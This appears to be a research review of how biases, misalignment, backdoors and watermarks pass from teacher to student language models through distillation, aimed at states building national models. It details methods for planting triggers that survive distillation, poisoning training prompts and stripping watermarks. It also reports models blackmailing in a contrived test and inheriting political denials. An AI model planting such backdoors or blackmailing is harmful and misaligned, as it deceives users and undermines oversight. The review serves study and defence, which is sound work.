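Draganov and colleagues used prose instead of numbers in Phantom Transfer, the experiment that made GPT-4.1 favour the United Kingdom. They also told teachers to favour Ronald Reagan, Stalin or Catholicism, and each time they asked for brief answers and filtered out references to the subject. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity. For example, the pro-British teacher explained an API as "A software intermediary." The control students trained on answers from the same teacher when it was asked to be brief but not told to favour anything.

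The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the first four students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers used 50 different wordings to ask each student for its favourite leader, religion or country. Students showed the preference in nearly every combination of teacher, student and subject, while the rate among control students stayed near zero. The clearest exception was the preference for Stalin when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently well-aligned model may refuse to adopt a Stalin-loving persona, whatever its instructions.

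The researchers later trained students from three more model families on 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers per subject. The table shows how often these students, and the two GPT students, named the favoured subject. The GPT students were trained on larger sets, from which the researchers had removed a random tenth.

| Student of Gemma-3-12B | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
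| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |

The clean controls for Qwen, Llama and Gemma-4 all scored 0%. If each student answered each question once, which seems likely from the round figures, sampling error could move a rate by up to 14 points either way, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The large differences are harder to explain. Qwen3-14B almost always named Reagan but seldom Catholicism, while Gemma-4 did the reverse. Gemma-4 was the student least affected by the Reagan data, even though it comes from the same developer as the teacher. An adopting state therefore can't judge its risk from how closely its model is related to the teacher, or from a test for one subject.

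The preference often spread to neighbouring subjects. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of its answers, or 88% counting closely related answers such as Eastern Orthodoxy. For Stalin, the same broader count raised the figure from 33% to 55%. In an earlier round of experiments, students of a pro-Stalin teacher often chose Lenin instead.

These questions measure stated favourites. They do not test whether a student that names Reagan would also slant a summary of tax policy, which would matter more to a government.

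### What governed the strength

Draganov and colleagues varied the proportion of affected answers by mixing in clean ones. A Gemma-3 student trained on 2,000 pro-Catholic answers and 3,000 clean ones changed as much as one trained on 4,000 pro-Catholic answers and 6,000 clean ones. They conclude that the proportion of affected answers matters, not the absolute number. Earlier work on planted triggers had found that the absolute number matters instead, possibly because clean text that never contains the trigger does nothing to counteract it.

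A developer that combines many sources would benefit if the share of affected answers is what counts, but this comparison may be weaker evidence for that than it seems. The researchers have also said that open-ended affected answers had no effect when mixed half and half with clean ones. If so, two sets with 40% affected answers could match because neither had an effect. The comparison would then show that heavy dilution stops the effect, but not how the effect grows with the share.

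The share is also measured within the fine-tuning set, not across all of the student's training text. Foreign answers can be a tiny part of a national model's total training text and still make up much of the text in its last training stage, as Gemma 2's answers did in the later Japanese Swallow models.

The kind of prompt made a large difference. Students named Catholicism more than 50% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time when the prompts were moderately open-ended. A teacher has many more choices that can reveal a preference when it writes a story than when it solves an arithmetic problem. Distilling only a narrow technical subject should therefore reduce inheritance between families too.

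However, open-ended affected answers passed on the preference much more effectively when the researchers combined them with affected answers to narrow questions than when they combined them with clean answers. The narrow answers may carry a little of the preference themselves, or the clean answers may train the student back towards ordinary behaviour. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

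Draganov and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini favour each of 30 public figures in turn, then trained Gemma-3 students with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same answers. Preference rose for a larger share of the figures in the 27-billion-parameter student than in the smaller ones. In the smaller students, it tended to rise more for people they already admired, but this pattern was much noisier in the largest student. The national models built on Qwen's 32-billion-parameter networks are larger than any student in this test.

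The strength of the transfer also depended on the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* used Draganov and colleagues' Catholicism data to train Gemma-3-4B. The student named Catholicism 54% of the time with LoRA of rank 8, 26% with rank 256 and 14% with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Some transfer therefore survived full fine-tuning, even though the data set was far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of number lists that full fine-tuning needed.

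More obvious bias in the text did not produce more transfer. Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector instead of an instruction to make the teacher favour a subject, and they did not filter its answers. Many of the answers expressed the preference openly, yet in most settings the students named the subject or a close relative less than 20% of the time. The researchers call this result confusing. It fits poorly with the view that subliminal learning is the distillation of a steering vector, at least when the student learns from prose written by a teacher from another family.

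Some traits did not transfer between families. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then collected its answers to unrelated everyday instructions. A second copy of the same Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. A skill like this may leave no trace in everyday prose that would affect another family in the same way, whereas admiration for a country shapes the choice of examples and tone in ways that many models have learned to associate with such admiration.

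### Rewording other people's text

In another line of work, the teacher only rewords text that someone else wrote. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model to be misaligned, then instructed it to paraphrase answers from a public data set without changing their meaning. An AI judge removed the paraphrases that it scored as harmful. A student trained on 10,000 of the rest gave misaligned answers to 5.5% of test questions, compared with about 0.3% for the untrained model. The figure rose to 7.1% when the researchers chose the paraphrases with the most divergence tokens.

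Those percentages are not evidence of transfer between families, because the teacher was made by training the student's own Llama model to be misaligned. When the researchers paired Llama with Qwen, they found only minimal effects. A Llama student became somewhat more misaligned after learning from a Qwen teacher, but a Qwen student did not pick up misalignment from a Llama teacher. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer between two models can change greatly when the teacher and student swap roles.

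Even the shared-model result is not purely about style. When asked to reword advice on staying healthy, the misaligned teacher recommended high-calorie food and less sleep. The judge caught that example but let through some rewordings with imperfect scores, so milder changes of meaning could have remained.

The contrast with Phantom Transfer suggests that a trait crosses families mainly through the content of the teacher's answers, and less through their wording. This would explain why open-ended prompts, which leave the content up to the teacher, worked best. It would also explain why the preferences in Phantom Transfer survived when another model reworded every answer, since rewording a story or a list keeps most of its contents.

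### Subliminal learning or subtle generalisation?

Many researchers doubt that Phantom Transfer is subliminal learning. They think the filtered answers still contain faint cues to the subject and that the student generalises from them, as it would from any other pattern in its training data. One of the pro-British teacher's answers, a list of things people forget for a party, reads "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." An American would have written "trash bags" instead of "bin liners". A better-informed AI judge later removed this answer, but many fainter cues of the same kind could remain.

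*Covert Influence Between Language Models* (Shah, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "covert influence" for every case in which innocuous-looking text changes a model's behaviour. It reserves "subliminal learning" for cases where nobody would expect the trait to pass between models, as with numbers. It calls the effect in prose "subtle generalisation", a term it credits to Fabien Roger.

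Their evidence comes from two ways of ranking training examples. For the first, they computed a direction in a model's activations that separates answers expressing a liking for an animal from answers that don't, then scored each training example by how far its activations pointed in that direction. The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, had a preference for one of 19 animals at a time. Training on the 10,000 highest-scoring of its filtered prose answers passed on the preference more strongly than training on the 10,000 lowest-scoring. Its lists of numbers also passed on the preference, but ranking them made no reliable difference.

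This suggests that the signal in prose involves features the model associates with the animal, while the signal in numbers does not. Shah and colleagues infer that a human reader could in principle find the cues in the prose. But their score is only a proxy for a human reader, and a pattern visible in a model's activations may still be too faint for a person to notice.

The second ranking used the score from the log-linearity account, averaged over the tokens in each answer. Shah and colleagues used it to select examples for a Qwen2.5-3B student, which has different weights from the 7-billion-parameter teacher. The selection strengthened the transfer when the examples were prose, but not when they were numbers. It also worked for prose when the teacher was Gemma and the student OLMo, although students trained on random examples mostly caught up by the end of training. The researchers treat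 the result for numbers as inconclusive, because numbers may not carry any preference from one of those Qwen models to the other, in which case there was no transfer to strengthen.

Other tests have found cues directly in the Phantom Transfer data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* searched the Catholicism answers for words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found one in about every 200 answers. A stricter AI judge rejected about half of a sample of these answers, but only 2% of the others. When the same judge filtered a newly generated set, students named Catholicism about half as often. So the cues this judge could detect seem to account for a good part of the transfer, though this was a single run and a substantial preference remained.

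Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) also questions the filters, which may miss associations such as London with rain. In an informal test, Claude Opus 4.5 read 1,000 of the filtered answers for each subject, along with a description of the experiment. It often guessed the country or city but missed Catholicism and Reagan. In *GhostBusters* (2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda have since developed a method for identifying the planted trait without prior knowledge of it. There is therefore strong evidence that the data contain recoverable information about the trait, even though an ordinary reader would miss it.

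Draganov and colleagues give an explanation close to the objection. They suggest that models learn common associations during pre-training, which link subtle patterns of wording and framing to the subject. It is still disputed whether this is a different mechanism from subliminal learning. The log-linearity account could cover both, and they would then differ only in how widely models share the link between text and trait. British people say "bin liners", for example, so any model that has learned from human text can connect the phrase with Britain. The weak transfer through numbers between families suggests that the difference is one of degree, and that more than one model shares even some of the links between numbers and animals.

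The distinction affects which precautions would work. If a trait passes only through links specific to one model, a state can protect itself by pre-training its own base model. Inspecting the text would achieve little in that case, because a monitor built on another model may not detect the signal. Pre-training a separate base offers little protection if the trait passes through faint cues in prose, though a sufficiently good reader might find them. A state that pre-trains its own base therefore mostly has to deal with these cues.

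Such a state could struggle to find a good enough reader, because the AI models most capable of noticing that a data set leans towards a foreign country may be foreign models, which the state does not trust. And if the state uses soft distillation, there may be no teacher-written text to inspect. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the answers in English, and the teacher supplied only probabilities for the next token. The researchers had told the teacher to reply in Hindi, but blocked every Hindi token from those probabilities. With the most effective prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student of an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher still replied in Hindi to 83% of new English prompts, compared with 44% when the researchers chose the prompts at random. The two models belong to one family, so this is not evidence about unrelated ones, but it shows that there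 might be little text available for an inspector to read.

### Teachers that had no instruction

Phantom Transfer shows that prose can carry a trait between model families, but its teachers were following instructions and, in the main experiments, wrote every training answer. As in the shared-base experiments, both conditions probably strengthen the effect, so rates of 74% or 96% are a poor guide to what a national model would inherit from a teacher used only for its skill.

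Conmy instead used released models that already had an unwanted trait and did not instruct them to show it. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an openly documented model. Conmy then trained a student from another family on the answers.

The trait most relevant to a state was the teacher's handling of politically sensitive subjects. Qwen3.5-9B often refuses questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs or repeats the claims of Chinese state media, and it denied about 44% of the documented facts in the test. Conmy trained Llama-3.2-3B on Qwen's 20,000 answers after removing the 4 that another model flagged as sensitive for China. The Llama student then denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before this training.

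The untrained model is an imperfect comparison because it has not learned to answer questions as an assistant does. But the honest baselines in the same tests were near 5%, which leaves a gap of about 30 points. A student with an American base thus acquired a Chinese model's political denials from answers that hardly mentioned China. The source of the transfer is still unclear, though early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible. If so, a filter for China alone was too narrow.

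The second trait was distress. When a user keeps telling Gemma-3-27B that it is wrong, its replies become very unhappy. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers after filtering out any that expressed negative emotion. On a scale from 0 to 10, the student's replies averaged 0.68 for negative emotion, higher than the average for a similar student trained on Llama's answers. The trait was much weaker than in the teacher, and most of the affected replies were only mildly negative. Conmy also ruled out that the student behaved this way because it had come to identify as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google from the training data changed what the student said about its identity, but not how unhappy its replies were.

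How much the third trait, a tendency to blackmail, transferred depended heavily on the student. In a contrived test, a model acting as an office assistant can get its way by threatening to reveal an executive's affair. Gemma-4-31B did this in almost every trial. A Nemotron student trained on its answers did so in 26% of trials, up from about 5% before training. A Qwen student trained on the same kind of answers did so in 0% to 1%. So a student can fail to pick up a trait that its teacher shows in nearly every trial.

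Evidence from a commercial developer's own training supports the same conclusion. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned on examples but had not gone through any later training stage. It attributes two of the model's unwanted traits, blackmail in that same test and confusion about the current date, largely to the teacher model that wrote the examples. Nobody intended to pass these traits on. The case is weaker evidence about transfer between model families, since a company is likely to use its own models as teachers.

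In Conmy's experiments, one teacher supplied all the student's fine-tuning answers. He also used LoRA with a high learning rate, which may strengthen transfer. The denial rate might be far below 35% if a developer mixed Qwen's answers with human writing and answers from several other models. A developer has less reason to expect this if it relies on one foreign model for its whole instruction stage, even if it pre-trained its own model from scratch.

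## Experiments on planted triggers

The traits in the experiments so far could affect any answer the teacher wrote, but a backdoor shows only when its trigger appears. If a state collects a foreign model's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which contains the trigger, its student model has no planted behaviour to imitate. Distillation therefore seems more likely to remove a backdoor than any of the other three kinds of hidden trait.

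The chance that a set of n prompts contains the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the share of all prompts that contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one of every 100 million prompts, a set of 10,750 prompts has about a 0.01% chance of containing it. Huang and colleagues used that many examples to imitate o1. The chance is about 15% for 16 million prompts, roughly the number of exchanges in Anthropic's complaint of February 2026.

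The student would probably learn nothing from seeing the trigger once. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen student on 3,000 prompts. It learned a backdoor when 150 of them contained the trigger, but not when 60 did. To appear 150 times among 16 million prompts, a trigger would have to occur in about one prompt in 107,000. Even that might be too rare, because the experiment can't show whether the student needs a certain number of triggered prompts or a certain share. A random string is much rarer than that. The name of a large ministry might appear that often if the state collects prompts from its own officials, but the training set would then include the teacher's triggered answers, and an inspector could find them there.

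### Backdoors that nobody designed for distillation

Researchers first studied the question in image classifiers, where the trigger might be a small white patch and the planted behaviour might be a wrong label. Most of these backdoors tended not to survive distillation on clean images, according to the review of earlier work in *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) introduced backdoors designed to survive distillation. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), researchers uploaded a poisoned classifier to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, downloaded it from another account and distilled it into a student model that still had the backdoor.

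Early evidence on language models suggested that distillation removes backdoors. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled six Llama 2 teachers, each with a different known type of backdoor, into clean Llama 2 models. The triggers made the teachers comply with harmful requests. The training prompts came from Alpaca, the public set that Draganov and colleagues also used. When the trigger was present, the students gave harmful answers to between 0.7% and 5.7% of requests. Five of the six teachers did so for only 10% to 37% of requests, so their backdoors were weak to begin with. The sixth teacher is a better test because it gave harmful answers to 93% of requests, and its student did so for 2%.

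In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared hard and soft distillation. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and the teachers refused at least 98.5% of such requests. They then trained each student on either 3,000 of a teacher's answers to ordinary questions or 3,000 of its lists of numbers. Students trained only on the text refused 1.72% of triggered requests on average, slightly fewer than the untrained models (2.19%).

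Although the backdoor did not transfer, the same kind of training did pass on a broader trait. Mansurov and colleagues trained another teacher on school science questions, then trained a small Qwen student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's score on new science questions rose from 50.0% to 57.3%, while a student of a teacher without the science training scored 49.2%. What the teacher had learned about science evidently affected its other answers, whereas the backdoor left no usable trace in 3,000 answers. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the experiment does not show what millions of answers could pass on.

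### What the probabilities reveal

Mansurov and colleagues' other students were trained on the teacher's probabilities as well, and refused an average of 20.5% of requests that contained the trigger. They refused most often when they were trained on answers to ordinary questions and the trigger consisted of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The table shows each student's refusal rate on requests with the trigger.

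| Student | Untrained, common words | Trained on text, common words | Trained on probabilities, common words | Trained on probabilities, "BadMagic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 17.0% |

The likely reason is that part of a trigger can slightly raise the probability of the planted behaviour without producing it. Suppose the word "many" raises a teacher's probability of refusing from 0.01% to 0.1%, and 3,000 prompts contain it. About three of the written answers would be refusals, and a developer would probably filter them out. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities, rather than its written answers, would be exposed to the increase 3,000 times.

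These students learned from the probabilities of the teacher's 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. Commercial interfaces show far fewer, so the risk is much greater for a state that distils an open-weight model than for one that distils a closed model.

The results for "BadMagic" suggest that even a rare trigger can be passed on in this way, but Mansurov and colleagues did not test the students with other odd words as a control. Sumit and colleagues tested six random strings as well as their own trigger, "tq", and some of their Qwen teachers refused 99% of requests that ended in one of the wrong strings. Some of the refusals in the last column may therefore be a reaction to odd words in general.

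Sumit and colleagues also trained students on a mixture of text and probabilities, with no trigger in any prompt. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the students' rate of planted refusals for "tq" was within 0.4 percentage points of their rate for the wrong strings. This is weaker evidence for cleansing than it looks, because the researchers counted only answers that began with the exact planted sentence. By a similar measure, every student in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment scored 0%, including one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students worded their refusals differently. An inspector who searches a national model's answers for a teacher's known sentence could miss inherited refusals for the same reason.

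De Muri and colleagues had already shown that a model owner who expects distillation can plant triggers that also work in the student. They built the triggers from words that are each common in the prompts a distiller is likely to use but seldom occur together. When the trigger was present, a Llama 3.2 student distilled from a larger Llama 3.1 teacher complied with up to about 60% of harmful requests.

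The backdoor's success depended on how well the owner had guessed which prompts the student would be trained on. In one comparison, a trigger planned around Alpaca worked on 23.9% of requests when the student had trained on Alpaca, 7.8% when it had trained on ShareGPT, a set of real conversations, and 8.9% when it had trained on programming tasks. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests even without a trigger, so the two lower figures are not evidence of transfer. When the researchers planned for all three sets, the rates were 16.9% for Alpaca, 59.9% for ShareGPT and 36.9% for programming tasks. In their main tests, which used the best trigger found for each set, the backdoor usually passed to the student even through prompts the owner had not expected. The researchers attribute this to common English words appearing in every set.

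One of these backdoors also transferred between model families. A Mistral student distilled from a Llama 2 teacher that answered in French when it saw the trigger did the same 68.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% without the trigger. A Llama 2 student reached 62.8% with the trigger, so using a different family gave no protection. Triggered compliance with harmful requests did not transfer. The Mistral student complied about equally often with the trigger (20.7%) and without it (21.1%), so it had become less safe in general but had not learned the trigger.

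The French result matters for a state that pre-trained its own network, but only if the teacher's owner planned for distillation, the state trains its model on the teacher's probabilities, and the two models' tokens correspond well enough for the student to learn from the teacher.

### Triggers already in the prompts

An attacker can also put the trigger into the training prompts, which developers often gather from public sources. In Sumit and colleagues' main experiment, 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained "tq", and the teacher answered them with its planted refusal. When the string came at the end of the prompt, students in all three model families gave the refusal 95% to 97% of the time. The rates fell to 16% for Qwen, 47% for Llama and 79% for Gemma when the string was in a random position.

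Much of this did not depend on the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts, using human-written answers for all but the 150 triggered prompts, which they paired with the planted refusal. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students still learned the backdoor and refused 87% to 93% of the time. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. The teacher's ordinary answers seem to have helped it, perhaps because they are easier for a small model to imitate than human writing and so leave it more capacity to learn the few triggered examples.

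A trustworthy teacher is therefore not enough if outsiders can tamper with the rest of the data. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found the same in image classifiers. The teacher had no backdoor, but the attackers altered 10% of the training images to make the teacher mislabel them, and the student acquired a backdoor. The teacher's owner doesn't have to plan for distillation in either experiment, because anyone who can alter the training data could do the tampering. A developer that removes refusals before training would also remove Sumit and colleagues' 150 examples, but it would have more trouble finding 150 programs with a subtle flaw.

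The student's trigger can also work differently from the teacher's. Three Gemma teachers had learned to refuse when "tq" came at the end of a prompt, but they also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time when it was in the middle, but 85% to 88% of the time when it was at the end. An inspector who knew the teacher's trigger but tried it only in the middle of prompts could wrongly clear the student.

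### A shared base and a trigger that never appears

If a state takes the same-family route, its model may inherit a backdoor even if the training data contains neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The theorem for a shared base suggests why, since distillation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including those that connect the trigger to the behaviour.

*Beyond Owls* provides direct evidence that a planted trigger can pass from a teacher model to its students. The experimenters fine-tuned a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when a prompt mentioned a woman's name, and it did so 95.5% of the time. They then trained copies of the original model on about 90,000 lists of numbers written by the teacher, which contained no names and no French. These students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the prompts with a man's name or no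 name. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had not seen in training, so the students had learned something close to a general rule. The rate varied widely across three runs, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%.

These students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for number tokens. The backdoor also passed on through text alone, but this took 4.5 million lists. The one student trained this way first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its share of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues had used only 3,000 lists, which may be why their students learned nothing from text even when they had the same base as the teacher.

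The owner of such a teacher would not have to plan for distillation, but the experimenters made choices that favoured transfer. For the students that saw probabilities, they kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, which a state would have no reason to do. They also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. When they applied it at the same rank to all layers, students answered in French at most 1% of the time. A woman's name is also a much broader trigger than a string such as "tq", and a single rare string might not transfer this way at all.

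### Teachers that pass inspection

A state that tests a foreign model for backdoors before distilling it may still miss one. Chen and colleagues built image classifiers that labelled images correctly even when the trigger was present, and existing detection methods did not find the backdoor. Student models distilled from these classifiers on clean images still mislabelled images that contained the trigger.

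This requires an owner who plans for distillation, which is difficult. Chen and colleagues took a backdoor designed to survive distillation and masked it in the teacher, but it often failed to reach the student. Their successful version required optimising the trigger pattern first, then simulating a student while training the teacher. An optimised pattern can mislead even a network that has no backdoor, which makes it harder to tell how much the student inherited. *BackWeak* (2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring that the trigger have almost no effect on such a network. The students in this work also received more information than text would provide, because image distillation uses the teacher's scores for every label or its internal features. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a state's model could inherit from a language model's written answers.

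In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a related danger in language models. They produced weights that behaved well until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data, which brought out a planted behaviour. The effect persisted when they varied the data and the number of training steps. A state that takes the further-training or same-family route could therefore find nothing wrong with a foreign model, then activate the planted behaviour by adapting it. This can happen only if the foreign model's owner prepared the weights for later fine-tuning. A state that pre-trained its own network does not face this threat.

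### One subject that raises favour for another

Text alone can teach a model a conditional behaviour if someone designs the examples to do so. Draganov and colleagues adapted Phantom Transfer, their method of passing on a preference through filtered everyday answers, to plant a preference for Catholicism with Ronald Reagan as the trigger. They had Gemma-3 reword prompts while instructed to favour Reagan and, separately, write answers while instructed to favour Catholicism. They filtered out references to either subject, mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones, and trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on the mixture.

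They then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite religion. Overall, the four students named Catholicism most often when the question mentioned Reagan, less often when it mentioned the United States, and least often when it mentioned robotics or jazz or had no added subject. When the researchers used Catholicism as the trigger for favouring Reagan, the effect was much weaker, so an owner could not assume that every pair of subjects would work.

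The trigger was therefore a group of related subjects rather than an exact phrase. This makes a tester more likely to set it off by accident, since a question about American politics might be enough. Even so, these students were harder to audit than ones that always showed their preference. The 25,000 clean examples did not prevent the effect and may even have helped the students learn when not to favour Catholicism.

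This kind of backdoor requires an owner who planned for distillation and controls the prompts. An adopting state normally chooses its own prompts, so the result applies most directly to a state that trains on a ready-made set of prompts and answers, as the developers of K2-Think did. Draganov and colleagues did not test a teacher that receives someone else's prompts and slants only its answers about a chosen subject. In that case, the state's own prompts would supply the trigger, and a subject such as a neighbouring country would come up far more often than once in 100 million prompts.

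## Experiments with marks and altered answers sown by the teacher's owner

A company that sells access to a model also runs the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, so it can change those picks for some or all customers without retraining the model. It might do this to prove later that a student learned from its model, to make the student perform badly, or to give the student a habit of the company's choosing. Google already marks text from its Gemini chatbot, which could help to prove where a student's training text came from. American agencies have advised companies to spoil the answers they give to suspected distillers. So far, only experiments have shown that an owner could steer a student towards a chosen habit.

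### How a watermark works

The most widely studied watermark splits the vocabulary in two at every token. The software combines the last few tokens with a secret key to seed a random-number generator, which puts a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green list". The software then adds a constant to the score of every green token before applying the softmax.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) put a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list and added 3 to the score of each green token, which multiplies its probability relative to the other tokens by about 20. When all tokens are equally likely, this raises the chance of a green one from 25% to 87%. When the model gives 99.9% probability to a token that isn't green, a green one appears only about 2% of the time, so most facts and grammar are unaffected.

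A reader without the key sees nothing unusual, because the green list changes with the context. The owner can regenerate each list and count the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

When γ is 0.25, 80 green tokens out of 200 give a z-score of 4.9. Only a few unmarked texts in a million would contain at least that many by chance.

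*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text as the first watermark in a commercial product. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and chooses between them through a keyed series of random contests. Such watermarks are mainly meant to identify text written by AI, and the ability to trace student models is a side effect.

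### How the mark reaches the student

Sander and colleagues call the trace that marked text leaves in a model trained on it "radioactivity", a term borrowed from work on images. They had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They mixed marked and unmarked examples in several proportions and fine-tuned a Llama 1 model on each mixture. The two models come from the same developer but have separate weights. The mark made little difference to the student's scores on most standard tests, so a distiller checking only for quality would have had little reason to suspect it.

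The mark is too faint in the student's own text for an ordinary count to detect, so Sander and colleagues scored hundreds of thousands of tokens and concentrated on contexts that had probably appeared in its training data. If the student's weights were open, they fed it marked text and checked whether it predicted green tokens. When 5% of the training examples were marked, a model that had never trained on marked text would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring as high as the student. That 5% was 5,000 examples, about half as many as Huang and colleagues used to imitate o1. If the owner could only query the student through an interface, the test required about 10% of the examples to be marked and roughly 10,000 queries.

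An owner that has kept the answers it sold to the suspect can detect much smaller amounts of marked text. In that case, 1% was enough even when the owner could only query the suspect model through an interface. These are shares of the fine-tuning set alone. A national model whose instruction training came entirely from one marked teacher would far exceed all of them.

The test can also give badly wrong results. The prompts that bring out the mark are marked too, so a student that repeats phrases from them will seem to carry it. Before Sander and colleagues excluded such phrases, the interface test flagged a model that had never seen marked text, with an apparent chance of error below one in 10³⁰. Accepting a match announced by an owner that hasn't published its method therefore requires a good deal of trust.

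Marks also pass between model families. Pan and colleagues trained Llama students on 200,000 questions and answers from GLM-4, a Chinese model. In tests where the watermark depended on only one preceding token, they found the green-list mark in 10,000 tokens of the larger student's text with a false-alarm probability of about 10⁻²⁸, and the SynthID-Text mark with one of about 10⁻¹⁰. By contrast, lists of numbers seldom carry a preference between families.

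This is probably because a student can learn a watermark without sharing any of the teacher's associations. The green list after one context is unrelated to the list after another, so the student learns thousands of small, separate habits from its training text. Pan and colleagues found almost no trace of the mark after contexts that were rare in that text. By contrast, a disposition such as deference to a government affects answers to questions the student has never seen. Watermarks therefore show that text can transfer a pattern readers don't notice to an unrelated model, but they are weaker evidence about whether a general disposition would transfer too.

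A student is less likely to inherit a mark when more preceding tokens determine the green list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible contexts of one token and about a billion of two, so most of the longer contexts appear rarely or never in the student's training data. Sander and colleagues' false-alarm probability rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token to 0.04 with four, although the teacher's text remained about as easy to identify. SynthID-Text disappeared from Pan and colleagues' students once it depended on two preceding tokens. Whether a student of Gemini carries Google's mark may therefore depend on the number of preceding tokens, which Google chose for other reasons.

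Full fine-tuning made the watermark easier to detect than a memory-saving version of LoRA did, the reverse of the pattern in the experiments on favourite animals. Sander and colleagues found a false-alarm probability of about 10⁻³² after full fine-tuning on marked text, compared with 10⁻¹¹ after using LoRA. A state that trained every weight in order to keep out its teacher's preferences could therefore end up with a stronger watermark.

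### Rewriting and retraining

Rewording the training text weakens a mark but does not always remove it. Pan and colleagues had another model paraphrase the teacher's answers before training. When the green-list mark depended on one preceding token, the false-alarm probability in 30,000 tokens rose from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷, which is still strong evidence of the mark. When it depended on two, the mark was undetectable even in a million tokens. Detection of SynthID-Text became doubtful or impossible in every setting.

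A distiller can remove a watermark more effectively by working out roughly which tokens it makes more likely. Pan and colleagues removed every watermark they tested, either by steering the paraphrase away from those tokens or by correcting the student's token choices after training. The correction left the student's abilities almost intact. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a model did not learn from a watermarked teacher.

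A watermark lies only in the exact choice of tokens, and paraphrasing replaces many of them, but the preferences planted in Phantom Transfer survived paraphrasing. A state could therefore paraphrase its training text, find that the watermark was gone, and still have a model with its teacher's preferences.

Later training on other text also weakens a mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students trained to write watermarked text lose the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Sander and colleagues used a more sensitive test and still found a trace. They trained a student on a set with 10% marked examples, then trained it again on human-written conversations. The false-alarm probability rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so an owner could still have identified the student with confidence. This suggests that a state may not be able to remove everything its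 model took from a foreign teacher with a final round of local training.

A mark is harder to detect when the student answers in a different language from the marked text. Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English text and then tested its answers for the mark. The probability of a false alarm was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages. A mark might therefore be hard to find in a national model's local-language answers, though the teacher's owner could test the model in English instead.

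Even a clear match does not show how the text reached the student. Sander and colleagues mention that paid annotators sometimes use ChatGPT, so a developer can train on a foreign model's answers without knowing it. A student may also have learned from an intermediate model. Pan and colleagues found that marks can collide when a developer uses several marked teachers, as American agencies allege the Chinese companies did, which makes tracing even harder.

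### Antidistillation sampling

The owner of a teacher model can try to make a student perform worse, rather than trace it, by choosing output tokens that are poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this while keeping most of the teacher's answers correct.

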